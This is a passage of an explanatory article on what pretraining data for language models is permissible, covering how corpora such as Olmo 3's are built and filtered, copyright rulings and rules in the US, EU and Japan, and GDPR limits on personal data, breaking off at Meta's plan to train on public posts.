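# Which pretraining data is permissible: why there is no settled standard, and what developers do without one

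## What is pretraining data, and what could make it impermissible?

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in training a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In this stage the model works through a huge collection of text, called a corpus, and learns to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which average a little less than an English word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares those probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable next time. After trillions of these corrections the model can produce grammatical prose, recall facts, write computer code and do many other things that nobody set out to teach it. Later stages train it to follow instructions and decline some requests, but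 they build on what it learned in pretraining.

There is no agreed rule on what a pretraining corpus may contain. Developers who train models work under copyright and privacy laws that courts are still interpreting. Beyond what those laws require, they mostly follow their own judgment.

The size of the data makes that judgment hard to exercise. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit laboratory that publishes unusually full accounts of its data, built the corpus for one family of models. The institute started with 252.6 billion web documents. A person who spent one second on each, without sleeping, would need about 8,000 years. The finished corpus contained 5.93 trillion tokens, which would take something like 150,000 working years to read at an ordinary pace. People therefore write the rules and look at samples, while software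 makes nearly every individual decision.

### From Wikipedia to the web crawl

Corpora used to be smaller and came from sources that researchers already trusted. Google trained its 2018 model BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books, without any quality checks or filters, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports. The OpenWebText corpus relied on web users' judgment instead, collecting pages from Reddit links with at least three upvotes. Neither method yielded enough varied text for later models. More than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024). Developers then kept using Common Crawl partly out of habit. BigScience, a research collaboration,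 wanted a more carefully chosen corpus but included Common Crawl text anyway, because leaving it out risked making comparisons with earlier models unreliable. Wikipedia, one of BERT's two sources, now supplies just 0.04% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 corpus, even when combined with its sister project Wikibooks.

### How developers build a corpus

Developers first have to acquire the data. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. Most other developers who disclose their sources use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from a small US non-profit of the same name. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) describes the archive as central to most AI training. Common Crawl's archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports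 that the August crawl took two weeks and covered 40.2 million hosts, and that about a third of its addresses were new to the archive.

Common Crawl's archive covers only a small part of the web, its engineer told Baack. Pages are chosen using a score for each domain, called harmonic centrality, which rises with the number of other domains that link to it. Direct links count in full, while connections through other sites count for less (half at two steps, a third at three). Domains with high scores are more likely to be included in a crawl and have more of their pages saved. Most of the text is in English, and communities that few sites link to tend to be left out. Website owners can also influence what is collected through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should leave alone. The New York Times and Facebook both use it to keep Common Crawl away. Apart from filtering spam, the organization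 does not moderate content. Its director reasoned that researchers who want to measure hate speech in a country need an archive that includes it.

A saved web page is code, with menus and cookie notices around the main text, so the developer next chooses a program to extract that text. Common Crawl also offers ready-made plain text. In *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish model, the developers instead extract the text from the raw pages because the ready-made version contains leftover menus and stock phrases.

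Developers identify a page's language with a classifier, a model that scores a document for some property, and they must choose the score at which a page counts as English. Ettinger and colleagues chose 0.65. The Portuguese project in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used a cut-off of 0.87 with a different tool, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. With any one tool, a stricter cut-off excludes more pages that mix languages or use an unusual dialect.

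Removing duplicates can make a corpus much smaller. The Olmo 3 team cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion this way. Two thirds were exact copies of others, and nearly a quarter of the remainder were near-copies. For each set of near-copies, the team kept the most recently crawled version. Finally, the team removed long passages that recurred across documents. Removing duplicates bears on permissibility because models are more likely to reproduce a passage word for word when it appears many times in their training data.

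Filtering for quality starts with simple rules. A filter is any automatic rule or model that removes documents or passages before training, and Olmo 3's length filters alone discarded 40% of the original pool. Teams run these steps in different orders, and the Olmo 3 team applied its length and language rules before removing duplicates. The first round of filtering cost about $11,300 in rented computing, compared with roughly $2.75 million to train the larger model, which helps explain why developers like simple rules. A classifier then ranked the remaining text. The team trained it with chatbot conversations and plain explanations from a Reddit forum as good examples, and a sample of ordinary web text as bad ones. Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-ranking 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times. "Quality" here means resemblance to a helpful answer, which is a reasonable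 aim for a chatbot but makes less sense for judging poetry. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the field for applying loose ideas of quality to every kind of text alike.

Harmful text here means text that someone would exclude because of what a model may learn from it, whether or not others agree. Developers look for it with blocklists (lists of words or web addresses that trigger removal or further checking), with classifiers, and occasionally with human reviewers. For web pages, Ettinger and colleagues relied mainly on a blocklist aimed at spam and adult sites, which removed about 1% of the pool. They screened a separate collection of academic PDFs more carefully for personal information. A name and an employer are sensitive on a bank statement but not at the top of a conference paper, so the team asked of each file,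 "is this document type intended for public dissemination?" Two language models examined the opening of each file, and the researchers used rules they had developed with human annotators to decide from the results which files to remove. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs. The steps that the team lists for web pages include no such check.

The last step is choosing the mixture. The team trained many tiny models on different blends of topics and sources, then used their test results to predict which blend would score best. That blend had far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. The final corpus was 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code. Whoever picks the tests therefore also indirectly decides how much text about religion or cookery the model is trained on.

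### Four tests of "permissible"

A document can get through all of this and still be one that somebody thinks should have stayed out. Four different questions tend to hide behind the word "permissible":

- Is the text lawful to copy?
- Have the people with a stake in it consented?
- Is including it, or removing it, fair to the people whom the corpus describes or leaves out?
- Is it safe for a model to learn from?

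People who build corpora know that data can meet one standard of permissibility and fail another. In June 2024 Mozilla and EleutherAI, two non-profits, brought together 30 scholars and practitioners to work out good practice for open corpora. The resulting paper, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), treats openness, ethics and legal compliance as notions that overlap and compete. Baack, Biderman and colleagues point out that an act can be legal without being ethical, and that a project can hold to its ethical values and still break the law.

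An invented case shows how far the answers can differ. A nurse in a small town posts on a public forum for hospital staff about a man in his fifties who arrived barely breathing after an overdose. She lists what he had taken and how much, explains how the team revived him, and mentions an early sign she missed. Anyone can read the forum without logging in, and its robots.txt file allows all crawlers.

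Using the same text could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. The nurse wrote the post, so in most countries she owns the copyright without registering anything. Whether a developer may copy it for training without her permission depends on the country. Baack and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the EU and Japan allow such training under certain restrictions, while the position in the United States was more ambiguous. The post also contains medical details about a living person, and privacy law sets its own conditions for using them.

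Consent is at issue for three parties. The forum's operator has not objected to crawlers. The nurse chose to publish, but for colleagues, and perhaps years before she had heard of a language model. She cannot object through robots.txt because the operator controls that file. Her patient agreed to nothing. If public posting counts as permission, the nurse has given hers, but the post would still fail a standard that requires explicit agreement from everyone affected.

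Fairness is harder to judge, because it depends on the rest of the corpus as well as the post. Stranisci and Hardmeier distinguish representational harm, which covers negative portrayals of a group, from allocative harm, in which they include a group's underrepresentation. If most of the corpus treats drug users with contempt, a nurse's humane account makes their overall portrayal less negative. If a filter deletes every page that mentions drugs, drug users and the people who care for them disappear from the corpus. These are reasons to keep the post, but the patient's own interest is a reason to remove it, since his neighbours might recognize him.

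The post also has both benefits and risks for safety. Its account of how the team revived him could help a model advise a frightened bystander, but the amounts could help someone who means to do harm. Knowledge with both legitimate and dangerous uses is called dual-use knowledge. The effect of a single post also depends on what else is in the corpus, because medical textbooks contain much of the same information. Many people would keep the post, and some would want the amounts cut.

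Changing one fact changes only some of the answers. If the nurse releases her post under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it, that settles the questions of copyright and her own consent but doesn't protect the patient. Removing his age and the name of the town reduces the privacy problem, but the list of amounts is as risky as before. If she asks for the post to be removed a year later, granting her request respects her wishes but hinders researchers who need the corpus to stay exactly the same over time. Baack and colleagues use this conflict as an example of competing goals.

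A filter has access to very little of this. It can detect drug names, numbers and an emergency in the post, but the patient's wishes, the developer's country and the balance of the remaining corpus are facts about things outside the text.

### Data, model or outputs

People who agree about a document can still disagree about whether a rule should apply to the data, the trained model, or the model's outputs. A rule on the data would keep the nurse's post out of the corpus. A rule on the trained model would let the post in but set conditions on the model, for instance that it must refuse questions about lethal doses. A rule on outputs would have the developer check individual answers and block those that copy the post or identify the patient.

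Common Crawl's director told Baack that anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour should do it "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". In a comment on a proposed copyright reform, Common Crawl similarly argues that copyright should apply when a tool gives the public an entire protected book, but should not regulate mere reading.

News publishers object to the scraping and sharing of their articles, whatever a model later outputs. In the press release *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the trade group News/Media Alliance says these practices harm publishers' ability to license articles to AI developers. A rule on outputs would not help them if a model learned from their articles but never quoted one. The group also says that Common Crawl fails to honour removal requests. Common Crawl's executive director had earlier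 answered a similar accusation from The Atlantic. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) wrote that Common Crawl respects robots.txt and acts on removal requests, but cannot edit archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it filters the addresses out of later crawls. On that account, a rule on data works best before the first copy is made, because an owner who objects afterwards can be left out of later crawls but not removed from archives already published.

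Developers are also divided. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Meta's team for Llama 3 labeled toxic text, left it in the corpus and used the labels at a later step. Baack is wary of relying on later training to contain what filters let through. He doubts that containment can be enough as models grow, and notes that moderation work falls on people who often have precarious jobs.

This dispute comes partly from the four tests themselves. Consent concerns the taking of the text, so checking the model's answers comes too late to honour it. A developer can test for safety after training, because safety concerns what the model can do. But a check on answers works only while the developer controls the running system, because anyone who downloads a published model can run it without the check.

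## Does copyright law say which works may be used?

Copyright law gives owners control over certain acts, above all copying, but does not list which works a developer may or may not use. It protects almost every novel, news story and forum post from the moment somebody writes it down, usually until 70 years after the author's death. Whether a particular act of copying needs permission can depend on where it takes place, how the developer got the text, what the copy is for and whether the owner objected beforehand.

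Developers copy text at nearly every step of building a corpus, but lawyers argue more about two later stages, when a finished model may have memorized a passage and when an answer may repeat it. Copyright does not cover facts, ideas or an author's general style. A model that learned only those things from a book would contain nothing the author owns, but the developer would still have copied the whole book to train it.

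### Fair use in the United States

US law has no exception written for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copied work (a novel gets stronger protection than a factual text)
- how much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was
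- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the factors case by case, and the developer has to prove the defence. To assess purpose, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Developers often cite the Google Books case, in which a federal appeals court in New York held in 2015 that Google could scan millions of library books for a search engine that showed readers short snippets. Unlike a language model, that search engine could not write a book, so how far the precedent covers model training is still open to argument.

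The first US ruling on fair use and chatbots came on 23 June 2025, in Bartz v. Anthropic. Three authors had sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a federal court in San Francisco. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, websites that offer books without the copyright owners' permission. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Judge William Alsup examined the training, the scanning and the pirate downloads separately.

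Alsup found the training fair and called it "exceedingly transformative". He reasoned that Anthropic had used the books to teach a model to produce different text, and that the authors did not claim Claude had given any user a copy of their work. He also found the scanning fair, because each file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for, and Anthropic did not pass the files on. He ruled that the pirate downloads were not fair use. Anthropic had kept those books as a permanent library, including some it decided not to train on, and he doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought.

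The authors also feared competition from books that Claude might write. Alsup rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. He also declined to count the fees that authors might have earned by licensing their books for training, because he did not think the Copyright Act reserved that market for them.

The ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of other owners, and US law sets damages between $750 and $150,000 a work, with the highest sums for wilful infringement. Damages for the roughly 480,000 books that qualified could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

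The settlement is narrower than its size suggests. It covered a book only if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate collections, it had an ISBN or an Amazon identifier, and it had been registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The owners gave up claims over Anthropic's past conduct but kept any claims about Claude's outputs, and Anthropic got no licence for future training. The settlement does not require other judges to treat pirate downloads as unlawful, and no appeals court reviewed Alsup's finding that the training was fair use.

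The registration requirement also matters outside this case. The nurse in the earlier example owns the copyright in her forum post but almost certainly never registered it. In the United States, an author who registers only after the copying has begun generally has to prove her actual losses, which for a forum post are close to nothing.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided Kadrey v. Meta. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued over books that Meta took from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he gave most weight to its effect on the market. He reasoned that a model can produce endless competing books and so reduce human authors' sales, even if it never repeats their sentences. Lawyers call this market dilution. Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren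 failed because a child who learns to write cannot flood the market with books.

Meta won anyway, because the authors had barely argued dilution and presented no meaningful evidence of it. They relied mainly on two other harms. The first was that Llama could repeat their text, but even prompts designed to extract it produced no more than 50 words from any of their books. The second was lost licensing fees, an argument Chhabria called circular because an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles her to one. He stressed that the ruling affected only these thirteen authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general. He expected that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

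The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria treated the download as a step towards training and judged the two together, so the pirate source did not defeat Meta's defence. He postponed ruling on a separate claim that Meta had passed pirated books on to other people while downloading them.

In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in a Delaware trial court, rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence in Thomson Reuters v. Ross. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write short summaries of points of law, known as headnotes. Ross, a start-up, had trained a search engine for lawyers on questions and answers that a contractor drew largely from those headnotes. Bibas found that the use was not transformative, because Ross had copied the headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw. He also found that the copying threatened Westlaw's own market and a possible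 market for legal training data. But he weighed in Ross's favour that the headnotes involved only modest creativity and that Ross's users never saw them.

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit also ruled that Ross's copying was not fair use. Federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware must follow that decision. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect pending suits to test the reach of the reasoning almost immediately. Ross's tool does differ from generative AI. It found existing court opinions for the same customers that Westlaw serves, and it wrote nothing itself. A chatbot developer can point out that a model trained on novels does thousands of things that novels don't, though a novelist can answer that writing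 novels is also among the things it does.

In May 2025, before the California rulings, the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication report on generative AI training. The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. It considered non-commercial research likely to be fair use if users cannot extract the copied works. It considered commercial copying of vast numbers of works to produce competing material unlikely to be fair use, especially where the developer obtained the works illegally. The Office accepted market dilution as a harm, though it acknowledged that courts had not yet tested the idea, and it thought lost licensing fees should count wherever a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It also thought that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh against a developer without deciding the case. It advised the government not to intervene yet and to let voluntary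 licensing grow. Courts may consider these views but do not have to follow them.

US authorities openly conflict on whether lost licensing fees count as market harm. Bibas counted a possible market for training data, and the Copyright Office would count one in many cases, but Alsup and Chhabria refused. The question matters because almost any owner can claim to have lost a fee, while far fewer can prove that a chatbot reduced their sales. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, concluded on 5 November that US courts had not settled whether AI firms may train on copyrighted work. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits that month.

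### The European exception and its opt-out

The European Union has a written rule in a 2019 copyright directive, which predates ChatGPT. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organizations and cultural heritage institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 extends this permission to everyone else, including companies.

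Article 4 permits mining only if the miner has lawful access to the work and keeps the copies no longer than mining requires. Gauci (2025) explains in *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code* that the permission ends where an owner has "expressly reserved" the right "in an appropriate manner". For material on the public web, the directive gives machine-readable means as its example. An EU owner can therefore, in principle, opt out in advance with a line of code, whereas a US owner has to sue and then argue about fair use.

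The form of that reservation mattered in a German case. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets for AI training, over its use of his pictures. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim because LAION could rely on the research exception. It left the application of Article 4 open, as REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* notes. LAION had also argued that Kneschke's reservation was not machine-readable, according to SAA, a European society of audiovisual authors. A higher court in Hamburg upheld the dismissal in December 2025 and accepted this argument too, because he had written the reservation in ordinary language, which software could not reliably interpret when LAION collected the data in 2021.

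The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose reading of EU law binds national courts, now has its first generative AI case. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's example. One of its sites had reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Asked to summarize the article, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep, and critics who feared for the dolphins. None of this was in the article. Like Company also alleges that Google trained Gemini on its articles. It relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, which is separate from copyright, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

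A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union four questions, including whether training involves reproduction and, if so, whether the mining exception covers it. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges deliberate, urged the Court not to answer these two questions, which he considers hypothetical and inadmissible. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court's press release on the case, gives his reasons. Nothing in the file indicates that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Even if Google had done so, training is not an "online use" of a press publication, and the publishers' right covers only such uses.

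Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, answers these hypothetical questions for completeness, but warns that some of his views are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. That caution applies to everything he wrote about training.

On reproduction, he concluded that training does involve copying protected works. He examined the copying before and during training separately from whether the trained model is itself a copy. His conclusion matters because academics had disagreed. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, holds that training as such is not reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix an author's expression, though he would welcome more evidence about the technical steps. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues instead that training may involve reproduction. The dispute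 matters less to someone building a corpus, because the crawler's saved copy is a reproduction whatever happens to the text during training.

Szpunar also concluded that the mining exception generally permits training. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Like Company had argued that the exception could not apply because Google's training caused economic harm and was not scientific research. The research argument is weak, since Article 4 contains no research condition. The economic harm argument is more serious, because exceptions in EU copyright law must pass a three-step test: they may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice its owner. Szpunar applied each step and found that the test did not require a narrower reading of the exception.

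Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that, under Szpunar's reading, developers still may not collect from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or get around technical barriers. They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid way to object, and even a sentence in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. Under that approach, the Hamburg photographer's wording might count today, although it did not in 2021, because what software can understand has changed.

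Training outside the EU raises a further difficulty, which Szpunar analyses separately. Copyright law is territorial, so US law normally governs copying on a server in Virginia. But Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* reads this duty as applying wherever the training takes place, and suggests that the approach of Szpunar and his fellow Advocate General Rantos could give it fuller effect. The Court has not yet ruled on whether an author has a right to sue over copying in Virginia, which is separate from the developer's duty to adopt a policy.

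Szpunar wanted the Court to focus on Gemini's answers. He said that when Gemini retrieves an article from the web to answer a question, it may infringe the publisher's right if it gets past a paywall or another block, or if its answer keeps so much of the article's wording that readers no longer need the original. The publisher has no monopoly on the facts. This test does not depend on whether Google trained on the article.

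The Court's judges have begun deliberating but have not yet ruled, and the Opinion does not bind them. Cornelißen reports no date for the judgment. If the judges agree that the training questions are inadmissible, their judgment may not address training. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are also pending, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

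### Is the trained model itself a copy?

If a model contains copies of the works it learned from, the developer still faces copyright risk after training, because anyone who distributes the model may be distributing those works. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions within a week on whether a model contains such copies.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, but it still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the country. The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November because it found that the model did not store Getty's photographs, although its internal numbers were the product of learning from them.

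The Munich Regional Court decided GEMA v. OpenAI on 11 November. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court inferred that the model had memorized the lyrics and held that this was reproduction, even though they existed only as numbers spread through the model. It also held that the mining exception did not cover the memorized lyrics, because the exception is for copies that a developer makes to analyse a text, and analysis does not require memorizing a song.

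The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the evidence differed. GEMA could get the lyrics out of the model, while the London case proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion stored no photographs. But the rulings have different implications for developers choosing data. Under the Munich reasoning, a developer could lawfully copy a text for training and still infringe if the model memorized it, which gives developers a legal reason to remove duplicates. Both decisions are from courts of first instance.

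### Japan's broader permission, and laws still in dispute

Japan gives developers more freedom. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows anyone to use a work in any way necessary, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. The article names data analysis as an example of a permitted use, so it covers analysing a million novels for patterns but not reading one for pleasure. It applies to companies as well as researchers, gives copyright holders no opt-out and does not require the works to come from a lawful source.

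Article 30-4 does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. In 2024 guidance that does not bind courts, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gave the example of a database that its owner sells for analysis, since a developer who copies it without paying takes away its market. Getting around a technical block may also count against a developer if the owner plans to sell such a database. Training a model to reproduce particular works also falls outside the permission, because the developer then intends people to enjoy them. The agency told developers to avoid known pirate sites, but it did not treat a pirate source as enough by itself to remove the permission.

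Legislators elsewhere are still debating whether to copy or abandon such exceptions. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU JURI Generative AI Copyright Report 2026*, a 2026 European Parliament report criticizes opt-outs as impractical and incomplete. It proposes that courts presume infringement when a developer fails to meet transparency duties, unless the developer proves otherwise. This would shift a real burden of proof from authors to developers, since authors usually cannot see whether their books were in the corpus. The Parliament cannot change the directive by itself because the European Commission would have to propose a law.

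*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, lists such a presumption among the major barriers that AI companies avoid under the present opt-out system. Biga defends that system as a compromise, provided that owners have a clear and standard way to object. But he doubts that any rule can serve both sides fully, because easier access to data means less money for its owners. A legislature therefore has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

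Australian copyright law has no exception for text and data mining. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government, raised the possibility of one in August 2025. The government ruled it out that October after protests from writers and musicians. The debate continued, and in November 2026 Harfield, who writes for the Copyright Alliance, a US rightsholders' group, reported growing opposition to an AI copyright proposal in Australia.

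### One novel, obtained in three ways

Suppose a developer wants to train a commercial chatbot on a novel that is still in copyright. It could buy a copy and scan it, download the book from a pirate library, or crawl the author's website, where she has posted the full text with a machine-readable opt-out. The table assumes that all the copying happens in the place named at the top of the column, and that the chatbot does not reproduce the novel. "Settled" means that the answer follows clearly from a statute or a binding ruling.

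| How the developer gets the novel | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys and scans it | **Open.** Alsup found both the scanning and the training fair, but no appeals court has ruled on this for a chatbot. | **Open.** Szpunar would allow it unless the owner has opted out. The Court has not ruled. | **Settled: allowed.** Article 30-4 covers data analysis. |
| Downloads it from a pirate library | **Open.** Alsup rejected a permanent pirated library, while Chhabria judged the download together with the training. | **Settled: the mining exception does not apply.** It requires lawful access. | **Open.** The article requires no lawful source, but the bar on unreasonable prejudice could apply. |
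| Crawls it despite the opt-out | **Open.** US copyright law provides no opt-out, so a court would weigh the four factors. | **Settled: the mining exception does not apply**, if the opt-out is valid. Which forms are valid remains open. | **Open.** An opt-out alone has no legal force in the statute, but no court has tested how a technical block affects the permission. |

Even developers who buy books face legal uncertainty in Europe. Since 2024 Penguin Random House has printed a notice in its books that reserves them from the mining exception. The directive doesn't require owners of offline works to object in code, so such a notice may well be valid, and a developer who scans the book would then have no exception to rely on. It is also unclear whether a developer could keep the scans indefinitely, as Alsup allowed Anthropic to do, because Article 4 permits copies only for as long as mining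 requires.

A small change in the facts can also change a settled answer. If a university in the EU collected the novel from the author's website for scientific research, Article 3 would apply and her opt-out would have no effect. If a developer copied it in the United States and then offered the chatbot in Paris, both "settled" entries in the European column would become open, because the question about training abroad is unanswered.

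### What rightsholders and developers argue

Rightsholders' best argument is that training can harm their market. A developer copies entire books for commercial gain, then sells a product that can compete with them. Developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and rightsholders see no reason why the text should be free. Szpunar himself accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue (Schrepel, 2026, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*).

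Developers reply that copyright has never protected authors against competition as such. A crime writer may study a hundred crime novels and outsell them all without owing anything for what she learned. Licensing also has a practical problem. Szpunar recognizes that individual licences would carry considerable transaction costs, which is plausible for a corpus with billions of web pages and no record of who wrote most of them. The objection is much weaker for books and newspapers, where a few publishers control many works and can negotiate. Anthropic pirated millions of books, but it also bought and scanned millions, which was harder.

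Dilution is a question of fact, and courts have seen little good evidence of it. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not documented the harm he thought likely. The same gap exists in Europe. Schrepel, a competition scholar, counted 34 points in Szpunar's Opinion that make a claim about the market, 18 of them without a source. He concedes that several of these are standard economics, but apart from one disputed statistic, none is based on a measurement of traffic, prices or lost sales. A novelist whose sales fell after chatbots began to produce books like hers would have a better case than the thirteen authors in Kadrey if she could show that the chatbots caused the drop.

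Developers' best argument rests on the fact that in most cases nobody can recover a particular book from a trained model. If copyright protects expression, they say, courts should look for that expression in the outputs. Biga similarly argues that owners keep their rights over anything a trained system generates, so training is not the only stage at which to protect those rights, and may not be the best one.

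Rightsholders can point in reply to the Munich lyrics, which ChatGPT did reproduce. As with the news publishers' articles, a rule on outputs also gives nothing to an author whom the model never quotes. Whether she should get something depends partly on what copyright is for. One view is that it protects particular sentences from being copied and sold, so training a model that never repeats them takes little from her. Another is that the law should give authors a share in any new uses of their books, in which case the copying itself matters even if little of the text appears in the outputs.

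The opt-out is meant to satisfy both camps, but it works only for owners who can accept the consequences of using it. Schrepel points to a passage where Szpunar notes that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher who blocks them may also lose visibility in search. Szpunar later describes publishers as being in a strong bargaining position. Schrepel finds this hard to accept, because Google can replace one publisher's articles with another's more easily than a publisher can replace the readers it gets from Google. His objection concerns articles that a chatbot retrieves to answer questions. For training, Google offers a separate setting, Google-Extended, which Szpunar accepts as a valid way to opt out.

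Compulsory payment might not solve the authors' problem either. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, by a group of copyright scholars, warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly non-European multinationals supply AI as a service. Large companies can afford licences that universities and small developers cannot. Publishers might also keep the money instead of passing it on to authors, and could license a novel for AI training against its author's wishes.

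## What do privacy and criminal law exclude?

Copyright protects whoever wrote a text, while privacy law protects the people described in it, who often had no say in its publication. The EU's main privacy statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The nurse's forum post never names her patient, but neighbours could probably work out which man in his fifties had overdosed in their small town. If they could, the post contains his personal data.

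This is true even though anyone can read the post. People who post in public, like the nurse, usually have a particular audience in mind. The GDPR has no general exemption for public information, so a developer who copies a public page into a corpus needs a legal basis for processing the personal data on it. California's main privacy statute, by contrast, excludes most publicly available information from its definition of personal information.

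### The legitimate interest test

The GDPR offers six legal bases for processing personal data. Consent is the most familiar, but no developer can ask everybody mentioned on billions of web pages. Developers usually rely instead on "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent if the developer has a good enough reason for it and the people affected do not have a stronger reason against it.

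In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, how this test applies to AI. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The test has three steps, and a developer must pass all of them.

The developer starts by naming its purpose, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot that assists users can qualify. When judging whether a purpose is lawful, the Board tells regulators to consider other laws where relevant, such as copyright. A corpus that infringes copyright could therefore fail the privacy test too.

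The developer must then show that it needs the personal data. It fails this test if it could achieve the same purpose just as well with a less intrusive method, or with a model trained on no personal data at all. A developer will struggle to justify training a chatbot on phone numbers, but it has a better argument for ordinary prose, which is full of references to people that no software can reliably remove.

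Finally, the regulator balances the developer's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. Financial details and locations weigh more heavily than trivial facts, and children need more protection than adults. Much depends on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. To judge this, the Board looks at whether they published the information themselves, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether they have any relationship with the developer. A sentence in a privacy policy is not enough to create that expectation. The Board also worries that indiscriminate scraping could make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves.

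A developer that would fail the balancing test can add safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires. It could replace real names and email addresses with invented ones, skip websites on sensitive subjects, or wait between collecting the data and training so that people have time to object. The Board also suggests obeying robots.txt, though neither the nurse nor her patient controls that file.

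The Board left individual cases to national regulators, and two of them could apply these steps to the same corpus and disagree. *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), an article from the digital rights network EDRi, criticizes the Opinion's rushed timetable.

### Meta and the public posts

Meta became the main test case after it told the Irish regulator in March 2024 that it wanted to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The regulator raised concerns, the privacy group noyb announced complaints in 11 countries, and Meta paused the plan in June. It returned with a revised plan in April 2025.

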